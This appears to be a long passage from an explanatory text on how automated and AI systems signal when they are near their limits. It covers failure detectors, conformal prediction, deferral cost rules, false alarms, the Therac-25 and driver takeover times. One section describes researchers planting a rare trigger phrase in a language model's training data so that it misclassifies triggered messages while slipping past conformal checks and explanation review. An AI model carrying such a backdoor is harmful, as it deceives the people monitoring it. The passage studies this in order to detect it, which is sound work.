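Requiring both signals made the monitor usable, since people would soon learn to ignore an alarm that went off on 95% of successful runs. Even so, the most balanced version interrupted about one successful run in three. The stricter threshold halved that rate but missed more than a quarter of the failures and gave later warnings.

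### Predictors trained on past failures

Engineers can use recorded failures to train a second model to recognise signs of failure. *SAFE* (2025) does this for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The researchers run the robot on many tasks, label each run a success or a failure, and train a detector on the control model's internal activity during those runs. The detector outputs a failure score at each moment, and if the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over.

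Such a detector learns from recorded failures, and new surroundings can cause different ones. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE after changing the scene or the instructions, for example by adding clutter or rewording a request. They also built an improved version, SAFECAST, by adding altered runs to the detector's training data and to the data used to set its threshold. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught. For comparison, they also scored a rule that flags every run.

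| Robot and control model | Flag every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real arm, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real arm, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The altered runs helped in every case. But on the real arm with π0, both detectors scored below the rule that flags everything. Nobody would use that rule, which scores well only because the robot failed so often. Still, a detector that scores below it is missing many failures or raising many false alarms. These scores are averages over nine thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold could do better.

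Driving has a similar problem with false alarms. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a classifier that predicted which encounters with other vehicles would lead to failures when researchers varied a simulated drive. It used the time left before a collision, the distance and the relative speed. In all but one scenario, it found between 64% and 86% of the encounters that led to a failure, but only 12% to 41% of its predictions of failure were right. That may be good enough for choosing which simulations to run next, where a false alarm only wastes computing time, but in a car most of the warnings would be false.

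### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

None of these scores has a natural threshold. How many errors to accept depends on how much harm errors do and how disruptive interruptions are. Once someone has chosen a target, *conformal prediction* can set a threshold that meets it. KnowNo uses this method to decide when a robot should ask for help.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo then works as follows:

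1. The language model writes four possible actions, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from *calibration cases*, past situations for which people have marked the right action. Each case's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model gave that action a low probability. With *N* cases and a target error rate ε, KnowNo sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

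With 99 cases and a target error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score (100 × 0.9). If this score is 0.7, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. Say the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and 0.17 to a third action. Both bowls remain, so the robot asks which one the person meant.

The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Its score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score, in which case KnowNo keeps the right action among its options. In general, the options KnowNo keeps include the right action with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

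This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated. A poor model leads to a lower cut-off, which makes the lists of options longer, so the system asks more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, KnowNo still met its target, but it needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

#### What the guarantee covers

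The guarantee is an average over all requests, including those on which the robot asks for help. If the robot asks for help on 60 of 100 requests and acts alone on the other 40, the right action may be missing from the list in ten of the 100. If all ten are among the 40, a quarter of the robot's unaided actions are wrong, and the guarantee still holds. The robot may also act alone when its action is, by the model's estimate, more likely wrong than right. Had the probabilities been 0.45, 0.29 and 0.26, only the first option would have passed the threshold, and the robot would have taken it without asking for help.

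The guarantee also holds only on average across possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold, so that the true rate would meet the target for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

The guarantee also covers only the plan, not its execution, and it assumes that the person answers correctly. In an office kitchen, with a target of 85%, KnowNo reached the right plan in 87% of trials, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without any help, the robot completed 51%.

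Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment because each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. Ren and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but to do so it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials.

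#### When new cases differ from old ones

The ranking argument fails if new cases don't resemble the calibration cases. This is most likely at the operating limits, because edge cases are rare and the calibration set may contain none. Suppose engineers calibrate the robot in home kitchens and then send it to a laboratory, where the model gives a probability of 0.9 to the wrong container. The calculation includes no check for changed surroundings, so when only that container passes the threshold, the robot acts without asking a question.

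Shakhovska and colleagues measured this loss of reliability. They trained a classifier to predict which Telegram messages about the war in Ukraine would be forwarded most, and used conformal prediction to produce sets of answers meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets included it 93% of the time in January 2026, but only 82% by May, as the news changed.

They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model adapted to the same task. Over five months its accuracy fell from 70% to 59%, and the share of predicted sets that contained the right answer fell from 89% to 81%. If the model's uncertainty had grown in step with its errors, the sets would have become larger and kept including the right answer, so its confidence became a less reliable guide as its errors became more common. This is a small model on an unusual task, so the result doesn't settle how well the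 largest language models can estimate when they are likely to be wrong.

The word "conformal" also doesn't indicate which kind of error a monitor limits. FIPER's thresholds come from conformal prediction too, but Römer and colleagues calibrate them only on successful runs. Some of the thresholds therefore limit false alarms in familiar conditions, but none limits missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the false-alarm guarantee.

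### Warnings that come before the failure

A *leading signal* changes while the system is still working properly, so the operator has time to act before reliability falls. A *lagging alarm* sounds too late for this, after the system has become less reliable. Both can score equally well in a test that counts only how many failures a monitor detects.

Römer and colleagues found that some earlier monitors for robots identify failed runs quite accurately, but mainly because failed runs last longer. These monitors add up warning scores from the start of a run, so longer runs tend to reach higher totals. By the time the total is high enough to signal a failure, the robot may have been stuck for a while.

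FIPER's alarms come earlier, on average 30% of the way through the maximum length of a run. But they could still come after the error, since the robot could have dropped the block at 20%. To allow alarm times to be compared with error times, *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a frame-by-frame review of recordings to mark the moment when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing the object or getting stuck.

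Some monitors look both for signs of a coming error and for signs that one has already occurred. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans agree, because a contradiction may appear before anything goes wrong. Sentinel also has a vision-language model judge from video whether the robot is making progress on the task, which can reveal a problem only after it has begun. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) pair a detector of current failure with a model that predicts the consequences of an action before the robot carries it out. They report a good balance between accuracy and early warning, in simulation and on real robots.

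#### Predicting takeovers on the road

The gap between detecting and anticipating is very large in a study of ordinary driving. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected recordings from cars with driver assistance and tested models on 162 hours of driving by 150 people. Given five seconds of data, a model had to predict whether the driver would take back control within the next three seconds.

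In the easier version, the model had access to the brake, accelerator and steering signals. In the harder version, the researchers removed these signals and ended each recording at least one second before the driver began to act. They scored the models by average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over thresholds from lenient to strict. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of recordings that precede a takeover.

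| | Random guessing | Standard model | Takeovers caught by the best model at one false alarm an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's actions visible | 0.120 | 0.478 | 28% |
| Driver's actions hidden | 0.035 | 0.056 | At most 2% |

Most of the models' apparent ability to predict ahead came from data showing the driver's foot on the pedal. Giving the models up to a minute of earlier data, or adding video, hardly helped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recordings contain little advance information and suggest tracking the driver's gaze or physiology.

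The study predicts what drivers do, not when the automation will fail. Drivers initiated 92.5% of the takeovers, and some will have done so only to leave the motorway. The result therefore doesn't show that automation errors are unpredictable, but it suggests that takeovers are a poor source of examples for teaching a car to recognise its limits. The records don't distinguish takeovers prompted by danger from those made for other reasons.

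#### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues proposed a broader approach in August 2026. Their *competence envelope* is the range of conditions in which a model's predictions are reliable enough and its explanations accurately reflect how it reached them. They consider four ways a model can leave the envelope: the data change over time, there are too few training examples, someone tampers with the data, or the model runs on degraded hardware. A system outside its envelope should abstain, hand the decision to a person or switch to a simpler model. They stress that the signal to do so must come before errors occur.

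There is some evidence that an AI system's explanations can deteriorate before its predictions do. When researchers removed 70% of the weights in a text classifier, starting with the smallest, the importance it gave to different features shifted beyond the limit set for explanations, while its predictions stayed within their own limit. The predictions crossed that limit only after the researchers had removed 85% of the weights.

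The evidence that a warning would work in ordinary use is weaker. The researchers built a monitor that needs only new inputs and the model's response to them, not correct answers. On Reddit posts about climate, the classifier's error rate rose from 15% in 2019 to 35% in 2023, and ranking the periods by the monitor's readings gave nearly the same order as ranking them by error rate (a rank correlation of 0.90). On the Telegram messages, the correlation was 0.60. Both correlations rest on a handful of periods. The monitor's readings rose along with the errors, which makes it useful for detecting them before anyone has checked the answers, but these results don't show that it can give a warning before the errors occur.

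Withholding the 30% of answers that the monitor rated riskiest reduced the error rate on Telegram messages from 29% to 23%. Out of 100 messages, the system would still answer about 16 of the remaining 70 incorrectly, which is more than half of the original 29 errors.

### Errors that set off no alarm

Confident errors are hard to catch because a fault can leave every measured quantity unchanged. Shakhovska and colleagues prove this for checks that rely only on a model's predictions during testing. Two models might be identical except that one responds strongly to a certain input, such as a sensor that reads zero in normal conditions. If that input is zero throughout the tests, both models give the same answers with the same confidence, so comparing their predictions cannot tell them apart. When the input becomes active, one of them fails. In the researchers' demonstration, its accuracy dropped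 from 82% to 41%.

The proof shows that such a pair of models can exist. It doesn't show that such faults are common, but people can plant them deliberately. The researchers added a rare phrase to a fifth of the training examples in one category, and their language model then misclassified 99% of the messages to which they attached the phrase. The model's conformal results on ordinary messages barely changed. Inspecting its explanations for ordinary messages didn't reveal the fault either, because none of those messages contained the phrase. A monitor that examines each new input during use has a better chance of detecting the fault, if it flags the phrase as unusual.

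An honest mistake can also trigger no warning. On the motorway with the shifted lanes, suppose a lorry hides the cones and the car can see only the old white line, which no longer marks the lane. The weather, speed and lane markings all satisfy the written list. The car reads the line correctly, and its confidence is high because the line is bright and unbroken. The picture resembles thousands of others in the training data, so its distance score is low. A failure predictor will help only if its records include a similar case of leftover paint. Conformal prediction can't help, because it only sets a threshold for scores that are all reassuring.

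Conditions that nobody foresaw won't be on the list or in the records of past failures. A distance measure has the best chance of detecting them because it needs no description of what might go wrong. But it can detect only differences that its inputs capture, and a threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless novelty will also miss some dangerous novelty. Some clinical models likewise miss dangerously extreme values.

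Engineers cannot find every condition in which a system fails by testing only near its known limits. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), simulated autopilots fail in unexpected situations as well as in borderline ones. In one test, a car merged successfully ahead of a vehicle that was 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle at 45 metres, the car waited for both to pass, although the second vehicle did not change which manoeuvres were safe. This failure was only excessive caution, but an engineer who tested only the smallest gaps would have missed it.

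A learned monitor is another component with its own limits. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* leaves out neural detectors of unfamiliar inputs because each would need separate training, its own evidence of safety and its own operating limits.

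## Deciding when to call a person

A system that can estimate its chance of error still needs a rule for how large that chance must be before it interrupts someone. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors do and how disruptive interruptions are, but also on how well the person would handle the case, which designers easily overlook.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the system errs if it handles a case alone, and *h* the chance that the person errs if the system asks. Let *E* be the cost of an error and *A* the cost of asking. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is *pE*. If it asks, the expected cost is *hE* + *A*, because the person may err too and the interruption has a cost either way. Asking is therefore worthwhile when *pE* is greater than *hE* + *A*, or

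(*p* − *h*)*E* > *A*

Suppose an error is 500 times as bad as interrupting the operator with a question, and an alert operator gets 5% of the cases referred to them wrong. The system should ask whenever its chance of error is above 5.2%. The interruption adds only 0.2 percentage points to that threshold, and the operator's error rate accounts for the rest. If the same operator gets 30% wrong at the end of a night shift, the threshold rises to 30.2%.

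The methods in the previous section estimate *p*. The relevant *p* is the chance of error in this case, since the average can be low even when a few cases are dangerous.

The chance that the person errs also depends on the conditions in which they answer. A tired operator overlooks details or responds too late, which counts as an error here. An alert operator may still lack a picture of the current situation, as Bainbridge's operators did when they had to take over quickly. Seeing the system's answer may also raise *h*, as the results of Shi and colleagues suggest for questions that the model gets wrong.

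The harm from an error can differ depending on whether the system or the person makes it, in which case each needs its own *E*. The burden of asking includes the operator's time, the delay, the disruption to other work and, where one person answers several vehicles, the wait for the others. It also includes any effect on how seriously the operator takes the next call.

High stakes alone don't justify a call. If the person is at least as likely to err as the system, asking makes things worse however large *E* is. But that doesn't make it safe for the system to carry on. If the system has a 20% chance of error and the night-shift operator has a 30% chance, with *A* at 1 and *E* at 500, the expected loss is 100 from acting alone and 151 from asking. A fallback with a loss of 20, such as a controlled stop, is better than either.

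### From rejecting a case to deferring it

Computer scientists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which a model may decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule in its modern form. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of *c*, the model should decline when the probability of its most likely answer is at most 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.1, the model should decline when that probability is 90% or lower.

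One minus that probability is *p*, so the model declines when *p* is at least *c*. This is the cost rule for a person who never errs, with *c* equal to *A*/*E*. When *p* equals *c*, the two choices are equally good. The rule is optimal if the model knows the true probabilities, but in practice it only has estimates, which are often poor near its limits.

Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for a model to decline a case. The case may be ambiguous, because the available inputs don't determine the answer, or it may be too unlike the training data. Neither reason alone justifies calling a person. If a scan is ambiguous because a blood test is missing, a doctor who can order the test will probably do better than the model. If no test could resolve the ambiguity, the doctor has to guess too, so the call achieves little.

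#### Learning which cases people handle better

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system considers the person's strengths and weaknesses as well as its own. In the paper's example, a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, often errs on a form without pigment. A model with only a reject option would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should answer even when its confidence is low. It should send the doctor more of the cases that the doctor knows well, including some where the model's confidence is fairly high.

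Madras and colleagues proved that the reject option is a special case of their method. The two are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same in every case, because that loss then adds a fixed amount to the cost of declining. But people are better at some cases than others. They may also be biased against certain groups, and the researchers argue that a less biased model should defer less often on cases from those groups.

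Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system from past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer recorded. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer". For each case, training rewards the output for the right answer, and also rewards "defer" if the expert was right.

With ideal training, the strength of each answer's output is proportional to the probability that the answer is right, and the strength of "defer" is proportional to the probability that the expert is right. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the expert has an 80% chance, "defer" is the stronger output and the system calls the expert. The system thus defers when *p* is at least *h*. Mozannar and Sontag note that a designer can easily include a cost for each call, which gives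 the cost rule.

A system that learns to predict and to defer together can also specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple model that can't fit two groups of cases at once, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If the model is trained without regard to the expert, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both. Training it to defer lets it concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert. This division minimises errors, but it sends most cases to a person, which is a poor result if calls are expensive.

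Much of the early evidence comes from simulated people. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic decision-makers because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in their chest X-ray test. A learned estimate of *h* also reflects the conditions in which the expert made the recorded decisions. A system trained on a radiologist's daytime readings may defer too readily to that radiologist at 3 a.m. Researchers have begun to study changes in which experts are available and how well they perform, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites related work on missing records of experts' decisions and on controlling how the workload is divided.

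### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases lie beyond a system's limits. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. A better detector that catches the same 90% but wrongly flags only 1% of the others still raises 99 false alarms.

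| | 5% wrongly flagged | 1% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Other cases flagged | 495 | 99 |
| All flags | 585 | 189 |
| Share of flags that are real | 15% | 48% |
| Real cases missed | 10 | 10 |

The first detector correctly classifies 95% of ordinary cases, yet 85% of its flags are false because there are 99 times as many ordinary cases as cases beyond the system's limits. If only 10 of the 10,000 cases were beyond those limits, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

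False flags also let people make errors in cases that the system would have handled correctly. For simplicity, suppose the system errs in all 100 cases beyond its limits and in no others, and the operator decides every flagged case alone. With no detector, there are 100 errors. With the first detector, an operator who gets 5% of flagged cases wrong makes about 29 errors, and the 10 missed cases bring the total to 39. If the operator gets 20% wrong, the total is 127, which is worse than having no detector. With the better detector, an operator with the same 20% error rate brings the total to only 48.

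The cost rule determines when flags start to do harm. Among the first detector's flagged cases, *p* averages 15%, so even ignoring the burden of interruptions, the flags help only if *h* is below 15%. A flat 20% for *h* is a harsh assumption, since people probably err less on ordinary cases than on hard ones. Even so, a designer who counts only the 90 real cases caught will overlook the errors people make on the other 495 flagged cases.

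An unflagged case is almost always fine. The first detector leaves 9,415 cases unflagged, and only 10 of them, or about one in 940, are real problems. An operator therefore has good reason to rely on the absence of a flag and will probably miss those 10.

Collision warnings in cars show that such rates are realistic. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) cites a simulation of several warning algorithms in which between 14.5% and 74.6% of alarms were false, depending on the algorithm and the situation. It also cites a field test in which 66 drivers received about one warning every 100 miles, nearly half of them false.

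### How people respond to unreliable alarms

The calculations so far treat *h* as fixed, but people who have had many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which is called the *cry-wolf effect*. Researchers use *compliance* to mean acting on an alarm, and *reliance* to mean trusting that all is well when no alarm sounds. It would be reasonable for false alarms to reduce only compliance and for misses to reduce only reliance. For example, if an alarm often sounds for no reason but never misses a fault, its operator should check each alarm but needn't check anything while it is silent.

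Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 half-minute trials, and participants had to press a key when it did. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants which kind of mistake to expect.

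False alarms did more damage than misses. People with the false-alarm-prone system took 1.69 seconds to respond to its correct alarms, compared with 0.41 seconds for people with the perfect system. They were even slower than people without any alarm, who took 0.91 seconds in the corresponding trials. Participants apparently checked the gauge before responding, yet they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. The miss-prone alarm didn't slow people down when it sounded, and they responded in 0.37 seconds.

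The false alarms reduced reliance too. The group that received them tracked the target worse even in trials where the alarm stayed silent, which suggests they were checking a gauge they could safely have ignored. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had found a similar pattern by tracking pilots' eyes. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system.

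This doesn't mean that designers should prefer misses. A fault did the students little harm, whereas missing roadworks can kill someone, and the cost rule fully accounts for that difference. The miss-prone alarm was also so poor that people learned to watch the gauge themselves, and they accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials where it missed a fault. People would be much more tempted to rely on an alarm that misses one fault in ten. Finally, half the trials contained a fault, and 56% of the false-alarm-prone system's alarms were real (40 of 72), a far higher share than for either detector in the table above.

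The cry-wolf effect is less clear in real control rooms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data on 497 alerts at five US facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to real ones and no more likely to ignore them. They often acted before the alert sounded. A comparison of five facilities could miss a modest effect, but the results may also differ from those in the laboratory because the controllers were already watching the aircraft and the alert was a second check on their own judgement.

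False alarms may still create extra work for controllers. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, reported that experts classed 313 conflict alerts, almost all of those they reviewed, as false. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said false alerts increased their workload, and 10 said they had become less aware of the situation. These are the controllers' own impressions, but they concern effects that response times would not show.

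### Alarms that state how likely a problem is

Grading the alarms can reduce the harm. Suppose the first detector labels 120 of its 585 flags "likely" and the rest "possible", and that 70 of the "likely" flags and 20 of the "possible" ones are real. A "likely" flag is then right 58% of the time and a "possible" one about 4%. If the operator errs in 5% of cases, the cost rule supports a call for the first group but not the second. For the "possible" flags, the system might slow down or gather more data instead, sparing the operator 465 interruptions. If it ignored them, it would miss another 20 real cases.

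Grading alerts only passes on information that the detector already has and that an on-off alarm discards, so it can't make up for poor detector scores. The operator also still has to learn what each grade means. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, varied the alert threshold and the number of alert levels for student pilots, and found that the pilots complied less as false alerts became more common.

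A quieter signal for uncertain cases might do less damage to trust. In *Cooperative warning systems*, a simulator study of 80 drivers, Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016) compared visual warnings with warnings that also made a sound. False alarms that combined the two reduced compliance. A designer could reserve sound for the cases most likely to be real, but if the system rates a real emergency as unlikely, the operator may treat it as routine.

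### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that relied largely on software for safety. It contained no machine learning, but it flagged problems and left a person to decide whether to continue. *The Operator Interface*, an account of the software in use during the accidents, describes two kinds of shutdown. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume by pressing the P key, up to five times.

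Some of the error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explanation. One operator testified that messages were common, that most had nothing to do with patient safety, and that she had become insensitive to them. Her instructors had told her that there were "so many safety mechanisms", and she believed an overdose was virtually impossible.

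*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes an accident at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator had typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, and quickly corrected it. When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause, which indicated a low-priority problem. A sheet on the machine described the malfunction as a "dose input 2" error. A technician from the manufacturer later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. The display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which looked like an underdose, so the operator pressed P to proceed.

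The patient had in fact received a massive overdose. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient might have received 16,500 to 25,000. He was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later. In April, the same operator was treating another patient when she got the same message after making the same correction. This time the intercom worked, and she went straight to the patient, but he died three weeks later.

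These messages came after an error, so even a clear one could not have prevented the first dose. A clear message might have prevented the second dose, and it would have given the hospital a reason to stop using the machine. Staff treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. The manufacturer's engineers tested it but could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital put it back into service four days before the second accident.

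Under the cost rule, *p* and *E* were both very high, but so was *h*. The operator saw an unexplained code and a misleading dose reading, and many earlier pauses had been harmless, so pressing P was reasonable on that evidence. She could not judge the problem, so the machine should not have given her the choice. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account, identifies both the obscure message and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault only blew fuses.

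In a 2026 opinion piece for Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, compares the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to AI systems whose human overseers merely approve what the AI does. He writes that operators restarted the Therac-25 "dozens or hundreds of times a day". The lower figure has some support, since a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. If nearly all of a coding agent's permission prompts are harmless, users could develop a similar habit of approving them without checking.

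### False alarms with a visible cause

A common reply is that people tolerate false alarms if they can see what set them off. Lees and Lee tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator, half of whom also did a distracting touch-screen task. Some drivers had no collision warning and some had an accurate one. Two other groups had systems that gave 17 alarms, only five of which (29%) signalled a real danger. In one of these groups, the other 12 were what the researchers call *unnecessary alarms*, which coincided with a visible but mild event, such as a parking car adjusting its position. In the other group, the 12 alarms came 100 metres before or after such an event and seemed random.

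Drivers rated their trust in the system with unnecessary alarms at 3.8 out of 5, about the same as the accurate system (3.3) and well above the system with random alarms (2.5). They braked at 82% of the unnecessary alarms but only 35% of the random ones, though the unnecessary alarms came when a car was edging into the road, which is itself a reason to brake. Better evidence comes from four dangerous situations, mixed in with these alarms or after them, where all the systems warned correctly. In those situations, drivers used to unnecessary alarms braked more often and slowed down more than drivers used to random ones, who were more likely to swerve.

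Naujoks and colleagues also found that unnecessary alarms did not reduce compliance, so the reply has experimental support, at least over a short drive. Lees and Lee's main drive lasted about 27 minutes, and they warn that drivers may come to find unnecessary alarms annoying. They also found no difference between the groups in a final, fast-developing emergency, though with only 16 drivers in each group they could have missed one. Kass's *Unnecessary alarms* describes situations in which such alarms led to little or no response from drivers.

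Tolerating interruptions can also be dangerous. The Therac-25 operator knew several common reasons for a pause, such as a low dose rate, and tolerated the interruptions so well that she routinely resumed treatment. Unlike the drivers in the simulator, who could check each alarm by looking at the road, she had no comparable way to check whether a particular pause was like the others. A visible cause therefore helps most when it lets the operator judge the present case quickly, which reduces both the time and effort each request takes and the chance of a wrong response.

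Operators can't see many of the things that make an AI system uncertain. A driver who sees cones ahead will understand a request to take over, even if the car would have handled them. If the car makes the same request because its camera image differs slightly from its training data, the driver sees an ordinary road, and the request seems as random as the alarms that drivers in the simulator learned to distrust.

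## How much warning a person needs to take over

A warning is useless if it comes too late to act on. Most of the evidence on timing concerns *conditionally automated* cars, which drive themselves within their operating limits. The driver may read or watch a film but must take over when alerted.

### From the request to the first deliberate movement

Suppose a driver is reading on a phone when the car beeps. The driver has to notice the sound, work out what it means, decide whether to brake or steer, get hands and feet back to the controls, and then act. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues set out these stages in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. In practice the stages overlap, since a hand can reach the wheel before the driver understands the warning.

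Researchers disagree about where takeover time ends. Some measure it until the driver's hands are back on the wheel, and others until the first conscious steering or braking. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) choose the second. Researchers usually count steering or braking as conscious once the driver turns the wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Grabbing the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about as long in an easy scenario as in a hard one, so it is a poor measure of whether the driver is ready. In the Volvo experiments, most of the drivers who crashed under the hands-on-wheel rule were holding the wheel.

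In the meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. They calculated this from 520 averages, each for one group of people in one set of conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took over after about 20 seconds, probably because they saw no reason to hurry. Takeover time therefore depends on when people choose to act as well as how quickly they can.

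Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of causes:

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device rather than not | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic rather than none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | +0.29 s |
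| Request the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request rather than no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

Holding a phone delays a takeover more than reading does, because the driver has to put the phone down first. Drivers also get better at taking over with practice. Many experiments ask the same person to take over several times within an hour, whereas the owner of a reliable car may get a request once in several weeks. Each of that owner's takeovers is more like a first attempt than a practiced one, so averages over repeated trials may be too optimistic.

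Takeover times from real cars are lower. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers that averaged 1.14 seconds. Many of these drivers were probably testers whose job was to watch the road, so their times would be a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a phone would take over. Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone.

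### Slow responders

Most people take over within a few seconds, but some need much longer, which raises the average above the typical time. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides about the meta-analysis, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that individual times could be far longer than the averages they collected, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A designer who plans for the average driver therefore overlooks the drivers who are more likely to crash.

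In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018) that the review lists, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to begin steering or braking, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long right tail, a seven-second warning would be too short for about 8% of these drivers, even though it is almost three seconds longer than their average. About 1% would need more than ten seconds. These estimates are pessimistic for an emergency, because the drivers were under little time pressure and some would have hurried if they had to. Still, a car model with many thousands of owners will often be driven by someone from the slowest 1%.

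A designer also can't allow for the slowest people by adding the same margin in every situation. Zhang and colleagues found that the average and standard deviation of takeover times rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow people down also make the slowest people harder to predict.

### Too little warning and too much

Many experiments have given drivers seven seconds' warning. Liang and colleagues describe doubts about that figure, including a finding by Gold and colleagues (2013) that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations in the review range from 5 to 15 seconds. They differ partly because the tasks and speeds differ, and partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a good takeover. Some researchers, for example, rate a takeover as better if it leaves a large gap to the obstacle, although drivers may get that gap by braking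 so hard that the takeover feels frightening.

Extra warning mostly gives people time to act well after they have taken over. Wu and colleagues (2024) varied the budget at 60 km/h, and the review gives their average takeover times:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

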